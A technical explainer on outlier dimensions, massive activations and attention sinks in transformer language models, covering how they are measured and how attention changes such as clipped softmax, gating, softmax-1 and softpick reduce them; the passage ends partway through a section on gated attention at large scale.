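# Training changes that prevent outlier dimensions, and their effect on interpretability

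## What are outlier dimensions, and how are they measured?

Outlier dimensions are a few coordinates in the internal vectors of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. On most tokens (words or pieces of words), their values are many times larger than those of the other coordinates, sometimes by orders of magnitude. The same coordinates are outliers whatever the text. They arise without being designed, and setting them to zero in a trained model usually ruins its predictions.

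Engineers encountered outlier dimensions as an obstacle to running models in low-precision arithmetic, and at first worked around them. Newer research changes training so that the outliers never form, by altering the attention mechanism, the optimiser that updates the weights, or the normalisation layers. These changes also interest interpretability researchers, because a network whose coordinates all behave alike might be easier to break down into understandable parts, though this has to be tested separately from whether the outliers are gone.

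### The parts of a transformer involved

A language model turns each token into a vector of d numbers, where d is usually somewhere from several hundred to several thousand. It keeps one such vector per token from the first layer to the last. This vector is the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. In the common "pre-norm" design, which Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026), in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, set out compactly, block i computes

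hᵢ₊₁ = hᵢ + Fᵢ(Norm(hᵢ))

Here Fᵢ alternates between an attention block, which moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward block, which works on each token separately. Blocks only add to the stream, so a large value added by an early block stays there until a later block adds its negative.

The normalisation step keeps the inputs to each block at a steady size. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and multiplies by learned scales g:

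RMSNorm(h) = g · h / RMS(h), where RMS(h) = √((h₁² + … + h_d²) / d)

Usually g holds one scale per coordinate, though some variants use a single number for the whole vector. The older LayerNorm subtracts the average of the coordinates, divides by their standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and bias to each coordinate. In both kinds of normalization, one very large coordinate increases the divisor, which makes all the other coordinates smaller.

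An attention block contains several heads. Each head computes from every token a query vector q, a key vector k and a value vector v, scores how well the current token's query matches the keys of the tokens up to and including it, and turns the scores into weights with the softmax function:

weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ exp(sₖ), where sⱼ = q·kⱼ / √(d_head)

The head's output is the weighted sum of the value vectors. Softmax weights are always positive and add up to one, so the weights on the tokens still total one even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head.

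### First reports

Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, described outlier dimensions in BERT, a text encoder that predicts masked words, and in several related models. They flagged a coordinate when its scale and its bias in a layer's final LayerNorm were both at least three standard deviations from the average, in at least half of the layers. Two of BERT-base's 768 coordinates, 308 and 381, met this criterion. Zeroing the scale and bias of those two coordinates in all twelve layers, 48 numbers in total, raised the model's cross-entropy loss from 2.30 to 4.53. Zeroing 48 numbers at randomly chosen ordinary coordinates raised it only to 2.31. Two public copies of BERT-base, built to the same specification, had their outliers in different positions, which suggests that the position varies by chance between training runs.

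A year later, Dettmers, Lewis and colleagues (2022), in *LLM.int8()*, found the same thing in models that generate text, at sizes up to 13 billion parameters. Their definition became the usual one. A coordinate counts as an outlier if it reaches a magnitude of 6 or more in at least 25% of the layers and at least 6% of the token positions. Between 6 and 6.7 billion parameters, the share of affected layers rose from 65% to 100% and the share of affected positions from 35% to 75%. The growth was smooth when plotted against perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text), although it looks sudden when plotted against parameter count. In a 6.7-billion-parameter model, they counted about 150,000 outlier values per 2,048-token sequence, all in six coordinates. Zeroing the outlier coordinates, seven at most, made perplexity 600–1,000% worse, compared with 0.1% for seven random coordinates.

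Counts like "six coordinates" depend heavily on the definition. Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, kept the threshold of 6 but dropped the requirement about layers and positions, counting any coordinate that exceeded 6 even once in their test batch. In a model with only 200 million parameters, they found 20 to 60 outlier dimensions out of 1,280 in a typical layer.

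### Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks

Papers often run three things together under the word "outlier".

An outlier dimension is a coordinate that is large on most tokens. One example is coordinate 1572 in Qwen3-Next, an open model from Alibaba. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *A Unified View of Attention and Residual Sinks* that it is consistently larger than all the other coordinates across tokens, although no value in the model's residual stream exceeds 38.5. They call such a coordinate a "residual sink".

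A massive activation is an extremely large value in one coordinate of the hidden state at one token. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) named the phenomenon and loosely defined it as a value above 100 and roughly 1,000 times the median magnitude in its hidden state. In LLaMA2-7B, massive activations occur in coordinates 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. The largest is above 2,000, while the median magnitude is about 0.2. In the short inputs plotted in the paper, at most four of the roughly 40,000 values in a layer's hidden state met the definition. Setting those four to zero destroyed the model's performance, but setting them to their average values changed almost nothing, so they act as constants that the network needs.

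An attention sink is a token that receives a large attention weight. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, found that after the first two layers of Llama-2-7B, every head attends heavily to the first token. When they ran Llama-2-13B on a long book with a memory of only the latest 1,024 tokens, perplexity rose to 5,158. Keeping the book's first four tokens plus the latest 1,020 lowered it to 5.40. Replacing those four tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their content hardly matters. Xiao and colleagues attribute sinks to softmax, which forces attention weights to sum to one. Attention that isn't needed elsewhere must still go to some token, and the first token is visible to all the others. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sink in Transformers*, a survey of more than 200 studies, add that a sink must also carry little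 information, since high attention to an informative token is to be expected.

Outlier dimensions, massive activations and attention sinks can overlap, but they don't always. Sun, Chen and colleagues used a version of the Dettmers criterion to find 10 outlier dimensions in LLaMA2-7B and 25 in LLaMA2-13B, and none of these dimensions carried massive activations. In Qwen3-235B, Qiu and colleagues found that the first token is an attention sink and has massive activations in coordinates 1806 and 1423. Coordinate 1423 is also large on most other tokens, so the same coordinate can be an outlier dimension and carry massive activations.

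Massive activations, attention sinks and outlier dimensions can also occur separately. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed massive activations and attention sinks independently of each other without making the language model worse. Qwen3-Next has weakened sinks and no massive activations, yet keeps its outlier dimension, so a method that fixes one of the three may not fix the others.

Published measurements of the same model sometimes conflict. Qiu and colleagues report that GPT-OSS, OpenAI's open-weight model family, has no massive activations on real tokens. But in *Measuring Maximum Activations in Open Large Language Models*, Chen, Tian and colleagues (2026) recorded a peak of 43,008 in gpt-oss-20b, which passes the massive-activation test. The two groups used different inputs, and Qiu and colleagues averaged over layers in their plots, which may explain some of the gap. The test's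 threshold can also exclude models with large peaks. Chen, Tian and colleagues found that 20 of 24 recent open checkpoints pass. Qwen2.5-1.5B fails despite a peak near 8,000, because the typical coordinate at that token is also large, about 14.

### Why no coordinate should be special

Going by the architecture alone, one would not expect outlier dimensions at all. Elhage and colleagues put the argument this way. Every block reads the residual stream through a full matrix and writes to it through another full matrix. Take any rotation R of the d-dimensional space, replace the stream h by Rh, and adjust the matrices to match. A block that reads with W now reads with WRᵀ, and since

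(WRᵀ)(Rh) = Wh

it receives exactly the numbers it received before. A block that writes with a matrix V now writes with RV. The rotated network computes the same function on every input, yet each of its coordinates is a mixture of all the old ones.

Normalisation complicates this only slightly. A rotation leaves the length of a vector unchanged, so RMSNorm with a single scale gives the same result in any rotated coordinates. Where there is one scale per coordinate, one can multiply the scales into the matrix that follows and rotate afterwards. LayerNorm, with its subtraction of the mean, does depend a little on the coordinates, but Elhage and colleagues swapped it for single-scale RMSNorm and the heavy tails remained. (The argument covers the residual stream only. Inside a feed-forward block a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so individual neurons there can have a meaning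 of their own.)

If the coordinates of the residual stream were arbitrary, a large feature would point in a random direction and contribute about 1/√d of its size to each of the d coordinates, or about 1/36 when there are 1,280. In trained models, large values instead appear in the same few coordinates. This means that the stream has a privileged basis, in which individual axes behave differently from random directions, and something in training must cause this difference.

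Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the standard optimiser. For each parameter θ with gradient g, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g

v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g²

θ ← θ − η · m̂ / (√v̂ + ε)

The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero (at step t, m̂ = m/(1 − β₁ᵗ) and v̂ = v/(1 − β₂ᵗ)). The learning rate is η, ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, and typical decay rates are β₁ = 0.9 and β₂ = 0.999. Adam divides separately for each parameter, so its step depends on the choice of axes. Suppose the first gradient for a pair of parameters is (1, 0). Adam takes a step of length η along the first axis. In axes turned by 45 degrees, the same gradient is (0.71, 0.71), and Adam moves by η along both axes, a step 1.41 times as long. Plain gradient descent would take the same step in either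 case.

### Kurtosis, and what a rotation does to it

Counting values above 6 requires an arbitrary threshold, so Elhage and colleagues proposed kurtosis, a standard measure of how heavy-tailed a set of numbers is. For one token at one layer, with μ the average of the d coordinates,

kurtosis = average of (x − μ)⁴ / (average of (x − μ)²)²

Both averages run over the coordinates of that token's vector, and researchers then average the result over many tokens. Numbers drawn from a Gaussian have a kurtosis of 3. The coordinates of a vector made up of features in random directions also have a kurtosis of 3, because the coordinates of each random direction look like Gaussian draws, and sums of Gaussians are Gaussian. A value well above 3 is therefore evidence of a privileged basis. But a value of 3 doesn't rule one out, as Elhage and colleagues point out, because the values of special coordinates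 could happen to be Gaussian.

*From Attention to Activation* (Kaul, Ma et al., 2024) works out the kurtosis for an idealised case, a vector of 2,048 coordinates filled with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 1, with 2,048 added to one coordinate. The variance is about 2,048²/2,048, or 2,048, and the average fourth power of the deviations is about 2,048⁴/2,048, or 2,048³. Kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, which is about 2,048 here. The exact formula, d − 4 + 12/d − 6/d², gives 2,044. An outlier of 2,048 is modest by the standards of real models. In the paper's GPT-2-style model of the same width, the largest first-token activations averaged about 57,000 across layers.

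Randomly rotating this vector preserves its length of about 2,048.5 but spreads it across all the coordinates, which then look like Gaussian draws with a standard deviation of about 45. The largest coordinate will be around 160, and the kurtosis falls from 2,044 to about 3. Elhage and colleagues randomly rotated the residual stream of a trained model and also found a kurtosis of almost exactly 3.

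Only the axes used to describe the vector have changed. The huge component is just as large, but it now lies along a slanted direction instead of a coordinate axis, and projecting the vector onto that direction recovers the old value. Rotation also preserves the angles between token vectors. If two tokens share the big component and differ only in their noise, the cosine of the angle between them is about 0.9995 both before and after the rotation. The first principal component (PC1, the direction along which activations vary most) rotates too and accounts for the same share of the variance.

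A kurtosis near 3 can therefore occur when training has produced a model with no dominant component, or one whose dominant component does not line up with any coordinate. Neither kurtosis nor the size of the largest coordinate alone can distinguish these cases. In the example, the largest coordinate fell from 2,048 to 160 with no change in the vector's length. Distinguishing them requires quantities that rotation does not change, such as vector lengths, the angles between tokens, or the share of variance along PC1.

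Kurtosis also responds weakly to mild outliers. In the same 2,048-coordinate example, an added value of 6 gives a kurtosis of only 3.6, while 20 gives about 58 and 100 gives 1,410. The maximum possible kurtosis is close to the model's width, so wider models can score higher even when their outliers are no worse. The result also depends on which tokens are averaged. In the 2,048-wide model just mentioned, trained in the ordinary way, Kaul and colleagues measured a kurtosis of 1,657 at the first token and 352 at the rest. Massive activations typically occur at the first token, so the figure for the remaining tokens is a better measure of outlier dimensions.

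### Why anyone wants them gone

Engineers care about outlier dimensions mostly because they disrupt quantisation, which means storing weights or activations in few bits. The simplest 8-bit scheme divides every number by the largest magnitude in the table, multiplies by 127 and rounds to a whole number. If the largest value is 60, an ordinary value of 0.2 becomes 0.42 and rounds to zero. When Dettmers and colleagues applied this scheme to a 13-billion-parameter model, its perplexity rose from 12.45 to 19.08, which is worse than the 14.43 of an unquantised model with 2.7 billion parameters. Newer models still have this problem. Chen and colleagues measured peak activations in 27 recent open checkpoints, and the peaks ranged from the hundreds in Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models to about 700,000 in Google's Gemma3-27B. Models with higher peaks tended to have larger 8-bit errors.

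Numerical stability is a second, less firmly established motive. Ordinary 16-bit numbers overflow at about 65,500, and Dettmers and colleagues hypothesized that repeated multiplication by values around 60 could push a large model past that limit during training.

For interpretability researchers the outliers are partly a puzzle, since theory gives no reason for them, and partly a nuisance. Much of the nuisance concerns sparse autoencoders (SAEs), a common tool for breaking activations into meaningful parts. An SAE is a small network trained on the activations x of a finished model. In the notation of Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, it computes

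z = σ(W_enc(x − b) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_decᵀz + b

The encoder W_enc maps x to a much longer list of numbers z. The function σ sets most of them to zero, for instance by keeping only the k largest. The decoder W_dec rebuilds x as a sum of the few directions still active, and training brings this reconstruction, x̂, closer to x. Each direction is a feature, which researchers hope stands for one recognisable concept. Simon and colleagues use "outlier" in another sense, for a coordinate whose average is large compared with its variation from token to token. They identify such coordinates as the reason many features never activate.

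An SAE also reads its input through a full matrix, so if the activations are rotated and the encoder, decoder and bias b are rotated to match, the SAE produces the same z and the same reconstruction error. In principle, a model whose outliers have only been rotated away from the axes is therefore exactly as hard to decompose as before, whatever its kurtosis. In practice, people usually train SAEs with Adam or a similar optimizer, which depends on the axes, so a rotation might still affect the result somewhat.

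## What happens when attention heads are allowed to attend to nothing?

An attention head usually has a narrow function, and on many tokens it has nothing useful to add to the residual stream, so its best output there is close to zero. Softmax makes this awkward because a head's attention weights must sum to one. In *Quantizable Transformers*, Bondarenko, Nagel and Blankevoort (2023) argued that models get around this constraint in a way that also creates outliers. When they changed attention so that a head could output almost nothing without this workaround, the largest activations fell by a factor of roughly 4 to 40, depending on the model and the method.

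### The "do nothing" explanation

Bondarenko and colleagues first looked for outliers in a BERT-base model fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They recorded every feed-forward output in layers 10 and 11 that was more than six standard deviations from the mean. These outliers appeared in only a few coordinates, and over 97% of the outliers occurred at full stops, commas and the special token that separates sentences. One attention head put almost all its weight on the same tokens, whose value vectors were small, so its output was near zero and left the residual stream almost unchanged.

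They found a similar pattern in a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and treats each patch as a token. The outliers were mostly on uninformative background patches, and a head in the next layer put most of its attention weight on those patches. Because the outliers in both models occur only at particular tokens, they are closer to massive activations than to outlier dimensions.

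The argument based on these observations begins with a head that should leave the representations of some tokens unchanged. During training, the head learns to concentrate its attention on common tokens that carry little information, and the value vectors of those tokens become small.

This requires very uneven scores. Suppose there are 128 tokens, 127 of them have the same score, and the remaining one should receive 99.9% of the attention. If its score is higher than the others by Δ, then

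exp(Δ) / (exp(Δ) + 127) = 0.999, so Δ = ln(999 × 127) ≈ 11.75

Heads in BERT-base have 64 dimensions, so each score is a dot product divided by √64 = 8. The raw dot product for the favoured token therefore has to be 94 higher than for any other token. Cutting the leftover attention by another factor of ten adds 2.3 to the score gap, and cutting it to exactly zero would require an infinite gap.

Normalisation makes a large gap harder to produce. Suppose one of the 768 coordinates in a BERT-base vector has the value a and the rest have a typical size of 1. Dividing by the root-mean-square size turns a into roughly a / √(1 + a²/768), so 10 becomes 9.4, 50 becomes 24.2 and 100 becomes 26.7. The result always stays below √768, about 27.7. Since doubling a from 50 to 100 raises the normalised value by only 2.5, the feed-forward block in the previous layer has to output a huge number to get a moderately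 larger one into the attention block.

Softmax never outputs an exact zero, so its gradient never fully vanishes, and each update can push the scores a little further apart. Bondarenko and colleagues therefore expect outliers to keep growing as long as training continues. Kaul and colleagues observed a compatible pattern in GPT-2-style models, where attention to the first token was stronger after longer training.

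Normalisation doesn't strictly force the previous layer to emit huge values, because larger learned scales or larger query and key matrices could produce the same gap. The argument describes one route to outliers, and experiments are needed to show that models follow it.

The part about attention sinks has since gained theoretical support. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) studies an artificial task in which the model needs attention only at a special trigger token. It proves that a single-layer softmax model can reach low loss on this task only by forming a strong sink at every non-trigger position. As predicted, trained models put nearly all their attention on the first token. When the researchers replaced softmax with a function that doesn't force attention weights to sum to one, the model did about as well and formed no sink. However, the theorem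 covers only sinks in a very small model and doesn't show that large activations must follow. Su and colleagues add that nobody has properly explained why the value vectors of sink tokens shrink, or how the shrinking and the attention reinforce each other during training.

### Clipped softmax and the gate

Bondarenko and colleagues proposed two independent remedies. The first, clipped softmax, stretches the softmax output slightly and cuts off whatever falls outside the range 0 to 1:

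clipped softmax(s)ⱼ = clip((ζ − γ) · softmax(s)ⱼ + γ, 0, 1), with ζ ≥ 1 and γ ≤ 0

With γ = −0.03 and ζ = 1, a weight p becomes 1.03p − 0.03, and clipping sets any weight below about 0.029 to exactly zero. If a head spreads its attention evenly over 128 tokens, each gets 1/128, or about 0.008, so all of them are clipped to zero. The head can therefore output zero without any gap between its scores. Clipped weights also pass back no gradient, so they stop pushing the scores further apart during training.

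In BERT-base, clipping only the upper end of the softmax, at one (ζ = 1.03), made little difference to the largest activation, which averaged 741, compared with 735 for ordinary softmax. Clipping only the lower end (γ = −0.03) reduced the average to 20, and clipping both ends gave 22.

A smaller γ of −0.003 barely helped, leaving the largest activation at 688. This is probably because only attention weights below about 0.003 then become zero. Even attention over 128 tokens gives each one about 0.008, so a head still needs uneven scores to produce zeros. The right γ therefore depends on the sequence length T, and Bondarenko and colleagues suggest setting γ = −α/T, so that a token counts only if it receives more than about α times the average weight. In a six-layer BERT trained on lengths from 32 to 256, values of α between 2 and 4 greatly reduced the outliers and kept perplexity good at every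 length.

The second remedy leaves softmax alone and multiplies the head's output by a learned gate:

gated attention(x) = sigmoid(G(x)) · softmax(QKᵀ / √d_head) V

The matrices Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the tokens, and sigmoid(u) = 1/(1 + exp(−u)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. For each head, G is a small linear layer that takes part of a token's vector as input and outputs one number for that token. If that number is −6.9, the gate, sigmoid(−6.9), scales the head's output for that token to about 0.1% of its size, whatever the attention weights are. In BERT-base, the gates add less than 0.009% to the parameter count in total.

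If the gate is almost fully open at the start of training, the model develops outliers much as before, and if the gate is nearly shut, it performs worse. Starting values between 0.25 and 0.9 worked for BERT, and between 0.1 and 0.5 for the vision transformer.

### Results on BERT, OPT and a vision transformer

Bondarenko and colleagues trained three kinds of model from scratch, each with two random seeds: BERT-base, the 125-million-parameter version of OPT (a family of text generators from Meta), and ViT-S/16, a vision transformer with 22 million parameters. In the table below, the first two rows for each model can be compared directly with the third. Performance means perplexity for BERT and OPT, where lower is better, and ImageNet accuracy for the vision transformer, where higher is better. The last column gives the same measure with weights and activations stored in 8 bits.

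| Model | Attention | Performance | Largest value | Kurtosis | Performance in 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Softmax | 4.49 | 735 | 3,076 | 1,294 |
| BERT-base | Clipped softmax | 4.39 | 21.5 | 80 | 4.52 |
| BERT-base | Gate | 4.45 | 39.2 | 201 | 4.65 |
| OPT-125m | Softmax | 15.84 | 340 | 1,778 | 21.18 |
| OPT-125m | Clipped softmax | 16.29 | 63.2 | 19,728 | 37.20 |
| OPT-125m | Gate | 15.55 | 8.7 | 18.9 | 16.02 |
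| ViT-S/16 | Softmax | 80.75% | 359 | 1,018 | 69.24% |
| ViT-S/16 | Clipped softmax | 80.89% | 73.7 | 22.9 | 79.77% |
| ViT-S/16 | Gate | 81.01% | 79.8 | 19.9 | 79.82% |

Both outlier measures describe the output of attention layers, not the residual stream. The kurtosis figures also aren't comparable with the per-token kurtosis defined earlier, which can't go much above the model's width (768 or 384 here). Figures in the thousands must therefore come from pooling the values of many tokens.

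Both remedies worked in BERT and the vision transformer without reducing performance. The small improvements in performance may not mean much, since Bondarenko and colleagues warn that they weren't consistent across settings and might not carry over to larger models. The effect on quantisation is much bigger. Quantising to 8 bits made ordinary BERT-base useless, with a perplexity of 1,294, but raised the perplexity of the version with clipped softmax only from 4.39 to 4.52.

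Clipped softmax failed on OPT-125m. The largest value fell from 340 to 63.2, but kurtosis rose elevenfold, perplexity got worse and 8-bit perplexity got much worse. Kurtosis can rise while the maximum falls because it does not depend on overall scale. If ordinary values shrink more than extreme ones, kurtosis rises and the extremes are still a problem for quantisation.

Bondarenko and colleagues had no explanation for the failure. It may be relevant that every token in BERT can attend to the whole sequence, whereas a token in OPT can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the number of available tokens varies from one to 512. With α = 4 and T = 512, the cut-off is about 0.008. A head that spreads its attention evenly over 20 tokens gives each of them 0.05, which is far above the cut-off, so a head near the start of a text can't attend to nothing just by spreading its attention. Whether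 this explains the failure is an open question.

The gate did not have this problem with OPT. In a version with 350 million parameters, it lowered the largest value from 253 to 65.4 and kurtosis from 2,689 to 261, and perplexity improved from 13.19 to 13.01. With 1.3 billion parameters, the largest value fell from 428 to 67.2 and kurtosis from 2,756 to 444, while perplexity rose slightly, from 12.13 to 12.21. Storing that model in 8 bits still raised its perplexity to 29.95, which is a serious loss but far better than the ungated model's 990. These were short runs of 100,000 steps with small batches, and much larger gated models were trained later.

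The gate works even though a sigmoid, like softmax, never reaches zero, so exact zeros can't be essential. An easy way to make the output very small seems to be enough.

A later paper, *Methods of Improving LLM Training Stability* (Rybakov, Chrzanowski and colleagues, 2024), tested clipped softmax in a text generator, an NVIDIA model with 830 million parameters, by raising the learning rate until training diverged. The unmodified model trained successfully at 0.006 and diverged at 0.008. With clipped softmax, it trained at 0.008 but diverged at 0.02, whereas normalising the queries and keys allowed training at 0.04. The clipped softmax test kept γ at −0.03 with sequences of 4,096 tokens, which corresponds to an α of about 123, far outside the recommended range of 2 to 4. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well clipped softmax can work.

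### Softmax-1 and the learned sink

A simpler change adds 1 to the denominator:

softmax-1(s)ⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / (1 + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

*Affine-Scaled Attention* (2026) credits the idea to Evan Miller, who proposed it in a 2023 blog post, "Attention is off by one". His formula is equivalent to adding an imaginary token whose score is always zero and whose value vector is zero. Attention to this token adds nothing to the output, and the weights on the real tokens sum to less than one.

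The extra 1 in the denominator makes little difference when scores are near zero. If all 128 scores are exactly zero, the real tokens still get 128/129 of the attention, or 99.2%. To bring their total down to 0.1%, every score has to be about −11.76, which a head can reach by lowering all its scores together. Under ordinary softmax, one real token has to score higher than the rest by practically the same amount, because adding the same number to every score cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

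Kaul and colleagues tested this on two GPT-2-style models with 130 million parameters, trained on web text and identical except for the softmax. With ordinary softmax, the first token received 46% of all attention and was the most attended token for 53% of head-query pairs. With softmax-1, these figures fell to 4% and 2%. Training was just as stable, and perplexity was 22.7 instead of 22.9. Softmax-1 also lowered perplexity by similarly small amounts in a 60-million-parameter model and a small Llama-2-style model.

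They also ruled out several other causes. GPT-2 and Llama models both favour the first token, despite having different activation functions, normalisation layers and position encodings. When they removed position encoding from a briefly trained GPT-2 model, the first token still received 10% of attention, down from 17%. In another model, they let the first ten tokens see one another, so that the first was no longer the only one visible to all. A single token still dominated, but it was the fifth. This supports Xiao and colleagues' explanation that softmax creates the need for a sink and the causal mask (the rule that tokens can't see later ones) determines which token serves as one.

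With softmax-1 alone, outlier dimensions remained on the tokens after the first, although Miller had expected it to remove activation outliers too. Su and colleagues report in their survey that softmax-1 removed the outliers and reduced kurtosis from 1,657 to 3.1, but the model that reached 3.1 also used a new optimiser.

The number 1 is arbitrary, and a natural generalisation is to let each head learn its own. OpenAI's gpt-oss models use the form

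weight on token j = exp(sⱼ) / (exp(b) + Σₖ exp(sₖ))

where b is a learned number for each head. Setting b = 0 gives softmax-1, and a very negative b gives ordinary softmax. A large b lets a head with modest scores stay nearly silent by default and respond only when some token scores highly. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that the term allows a head to pay no attention to any token. The larger model has 36 layers with 64 heads each, so the change adds just 2,304 parameters to its 117 billion. In practice, as *Heads of Security* (2026) describes it, the model appends b to the list of scores, applies ordinary softmax and throws away the last weight without rescaling the others. Su and colleagues list MiMo-V2-Flash as another large model with a learned term of this kind.

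This kind of learned sink has no value vector, so it can absorb attention but can't add anything to the output. That could be a limitation, because networks need the constants that massive activations supply. *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (2025) hypothesises that gpt-oss therefore still uses massive activations at the first token to supply a constant. Chen, Tian and colleagues recorded a very large peak in gpt-oss-20b, which is consistent with this hypothesis but doesn't establish what the peak is for.

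### Softpick

Zuhri, Fuadi and Aji (2025), in *Softpick*, wanted a function that gives exact zeros, drops the sum-to-one rule and needs no extra parameters. They replaced softmax with

softpick(s)ⱼ = max(exp(sⱼ) − 1, 0) / Σₖ |exp(sₖ) − 1|

Softpick gives a token a weight of exactly zero if its score is zero or below. If all of a head's scores are even slightly negative, the head outputs nothing. Negative scores still count in the denominator, so the weights sum to less than one and gradients can reach those scores. For scores of 2, 0, −1 and −3, softpick gives weights of 0.80, 0, 0 and 0, while softmax gives 0.84, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.01.

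Zuhri and colleagues trained Llama-style models with softmax and with softpick, at 340 million parameters on 52 billion tokens and at 1.8 billion parameters on 104 billion tokens. They counted a head as having a sink if its average weight on the first token exceeded 0.3. With softmax, 63% of heads had sinks in the smaller model and 15% in the larger one, while no heads had sinks in either softpick model. Replacing softmax with softpick also reduced kurtosis, pooled over all hidden states, from 33,511 to 341 in the smaller model and from 74,457 to 2,193 in the larger one.

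In attention maps for three sample texts, one head of the smaller softmax model attended almost entirely to the first token. The head in the same position in the softpick model attended to nothing on the first text, where all its weights were zero, and to a few specific tokens on the other two.

Performance held up only in the smaller model, where perplexity on Wikipedia text rose slightly, from 23.85 to 24.32, and accuracy on most benchmarks was about equal or slightly better. At 1.8 billion parameters, perplexity rose from 15.10 to 17.87, and accuracy on LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, fell from 49.4% to 43.5%.

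Zuhri and colleagues offer two hypotheses. One is that irrelevant tokens dilute the weight of relevant ones in long texts. A token with a very negative score adds almost nothing to the denominator in softmax, but it adds nearly 1 in softpick. Suppose one relevant token has a score of 5 and 4,000 others have a score of −2. Softmax gives the relevant token a weight of 0.22, while softpick gives it only 0.04. In a test of finding a password hidden in a long text, softpick did no better than softmax overall, and at about 4,200 tokens its accuracy was 66.5%, compared with 70.5% for softmax.

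The other hypothesis is that some heads permanently stop producing output. By the end of training, 9% of heads in the smaller softpick model and 21% in the larger one had almost no output on at least 95% of tokens. The share was still falling, so longer training might reduce it further. These heads may still be useful. When Zuhri and colleagues set near-zero outputs to exactly zero, the smaller model's perplexity rose from 26 to 65, while the larger model's hardly changed.

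They also compared several attention changes side by side in 340-million-parameter models. This is useful because most papers compare their own method only with ordinary softmax.

| Attention | Heads with a sink | Kurtosis | Largest magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 34.9% | 6,453 | 271 |
| Softmax-1 | 16.4% | 574 | 84 |
| Learned sink, as in gpt-oss | 8.8% | 1,800 | 107 |
| Gate on the attention output | 2.0% | 136 | 49 |
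| Softpick | 0.0% | 282 | 59 |
| Rectified only | 25.6% | 11,055 | 312 |

The "rectified only" version gives exactly zero weight to tokens with negative scores but makes the positive weights sum to one. It kept most of the sinks and had worse outliers than softmax. The gate, which can't produce exact zeros, had the lowest kurtosis of these methods. Both results suggest that a head mainly needs a way to scale down its total output, and that exact zeros on individual tokens matter less than Bondarenko and colleagues' argument implies.

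Softmax-1 looks weaker here than in Kaul and colleagues' experiments, where it almost eliminated attention to the first token. The studies used different architectures and measures, and the runs in the table lasted only 10,000 steps, too short for meaningful language benchmarks. Pooling all the hidden states also mixes massive activations at a few tokens with outlier dimensions on the rest, so we can't tell from a low kurtosis which of them a method has reduced.

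## Do the attention changes work in large language models?

The controlled experiments described so far used models with at most 1.8 billion parameters, and softpick's losses grew with model size. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested one of these changes, the gate, at a much larger scale in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*. They compared more than 30 variants of a 15-billion-parameter model and of 1.7-billion-parameter models at Alibaba's Qwen team, training on up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The best gate improved the models and removed most of their massive activations and attention sinks, but later measurements show that outlier dimensions remain.

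### Where to put the gate

The 15-billion-parameter model is a mixture of experts. Each feed-forward block contains 128 small networks, called experts, and a router picks eight of them for each token, so only about 2.5 billion parameters work on any one token. Each attention layer has 32 query heads, which share four sets of keys and values. Qiu, Wang and colleagues trained every variant of this model on 400 billion tokens. Most of the gates had the form

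Y′ = Y · sigmoid(XW)

where Y is the vector to be gated, X is the current token's normalised residual stream and W is a learned matrix. They tried the gate on the queries, on the keys, on the values, on each head's output, and on the final output of the attention block, after the matrix that combines the heads.

They also varied how many numbers the gate applies to each head's output. A per-head gate multiplies the whole output by one number, as Bondarenko and colleagues' gate did. A per-element gate multiplies each of the output's 128 elements by its own number, so it needs 128 times as many parameters. To check whether any gain came only from the extra parameters, they trained three ungated models with more heads or more experts. In the table, MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, scored in per cent.

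| Change to the model | Added parameters (millions) | Perplexity | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6.026 | 58.79 |
| 8 key-value heads instead of 4 | 50 | 5.979 | 59.78 |
| 48 query heads instead of 32 | 201 | 5.953 | 58.45 |
| Four more experts | 400 | 5.964 | 58.84 |
| Gate on queries | 201 | 5.981 | 58.74 |
| Gate on keys | 25 | 6.016 | 59.18 |
| Gate on values | 25 | 5.820 | 59.17 |
| Gate on head outputs, per element | 201 | 5.761 | 60.82 |
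| Gate on head outputs, per head | 1.6 | 5.792 | 60.05 |
| Gate on the block's final output | 100 | 6.017 | 59.41 |

The per-element gate on head outputs lowered perplexity by 0.265, while the best of the larger ungated models lowered it by 0.073. The per-head gate achieved nearly 90% of the per-element gate's reduction with less than 1% as many added parameters. But on C-Eval, a set of Chinese exam questions, doubling the key-value heads worked as well as gating.

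The gate worked better when each head had its own gate values. Sharing one set across all heads raised perplexity from 5.761 to 5.801. Adding the gate's output instead of multiplying by it gave 5.821, and replacing the sigmoid with an unbounded function gave 5.822.

### How much of the gain comes from removing outliers?

Much of the improvement seems to come instead from adding a nonlinear step between two of attention's matrices. In ordinary attention, a value matrix compresses each token's vector to 128 numbers, and an output matrix expands the head's result back to full width. With no nonlinear step between them, the two matrices act as a single linear map of rank at most 128. Qiu, Wang and colleagues argue that a gate between them makes this map more expressive. That would explain why gating the values or the head outputs helped, while gating the block's final output, after both matrices,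 did almost nothing.

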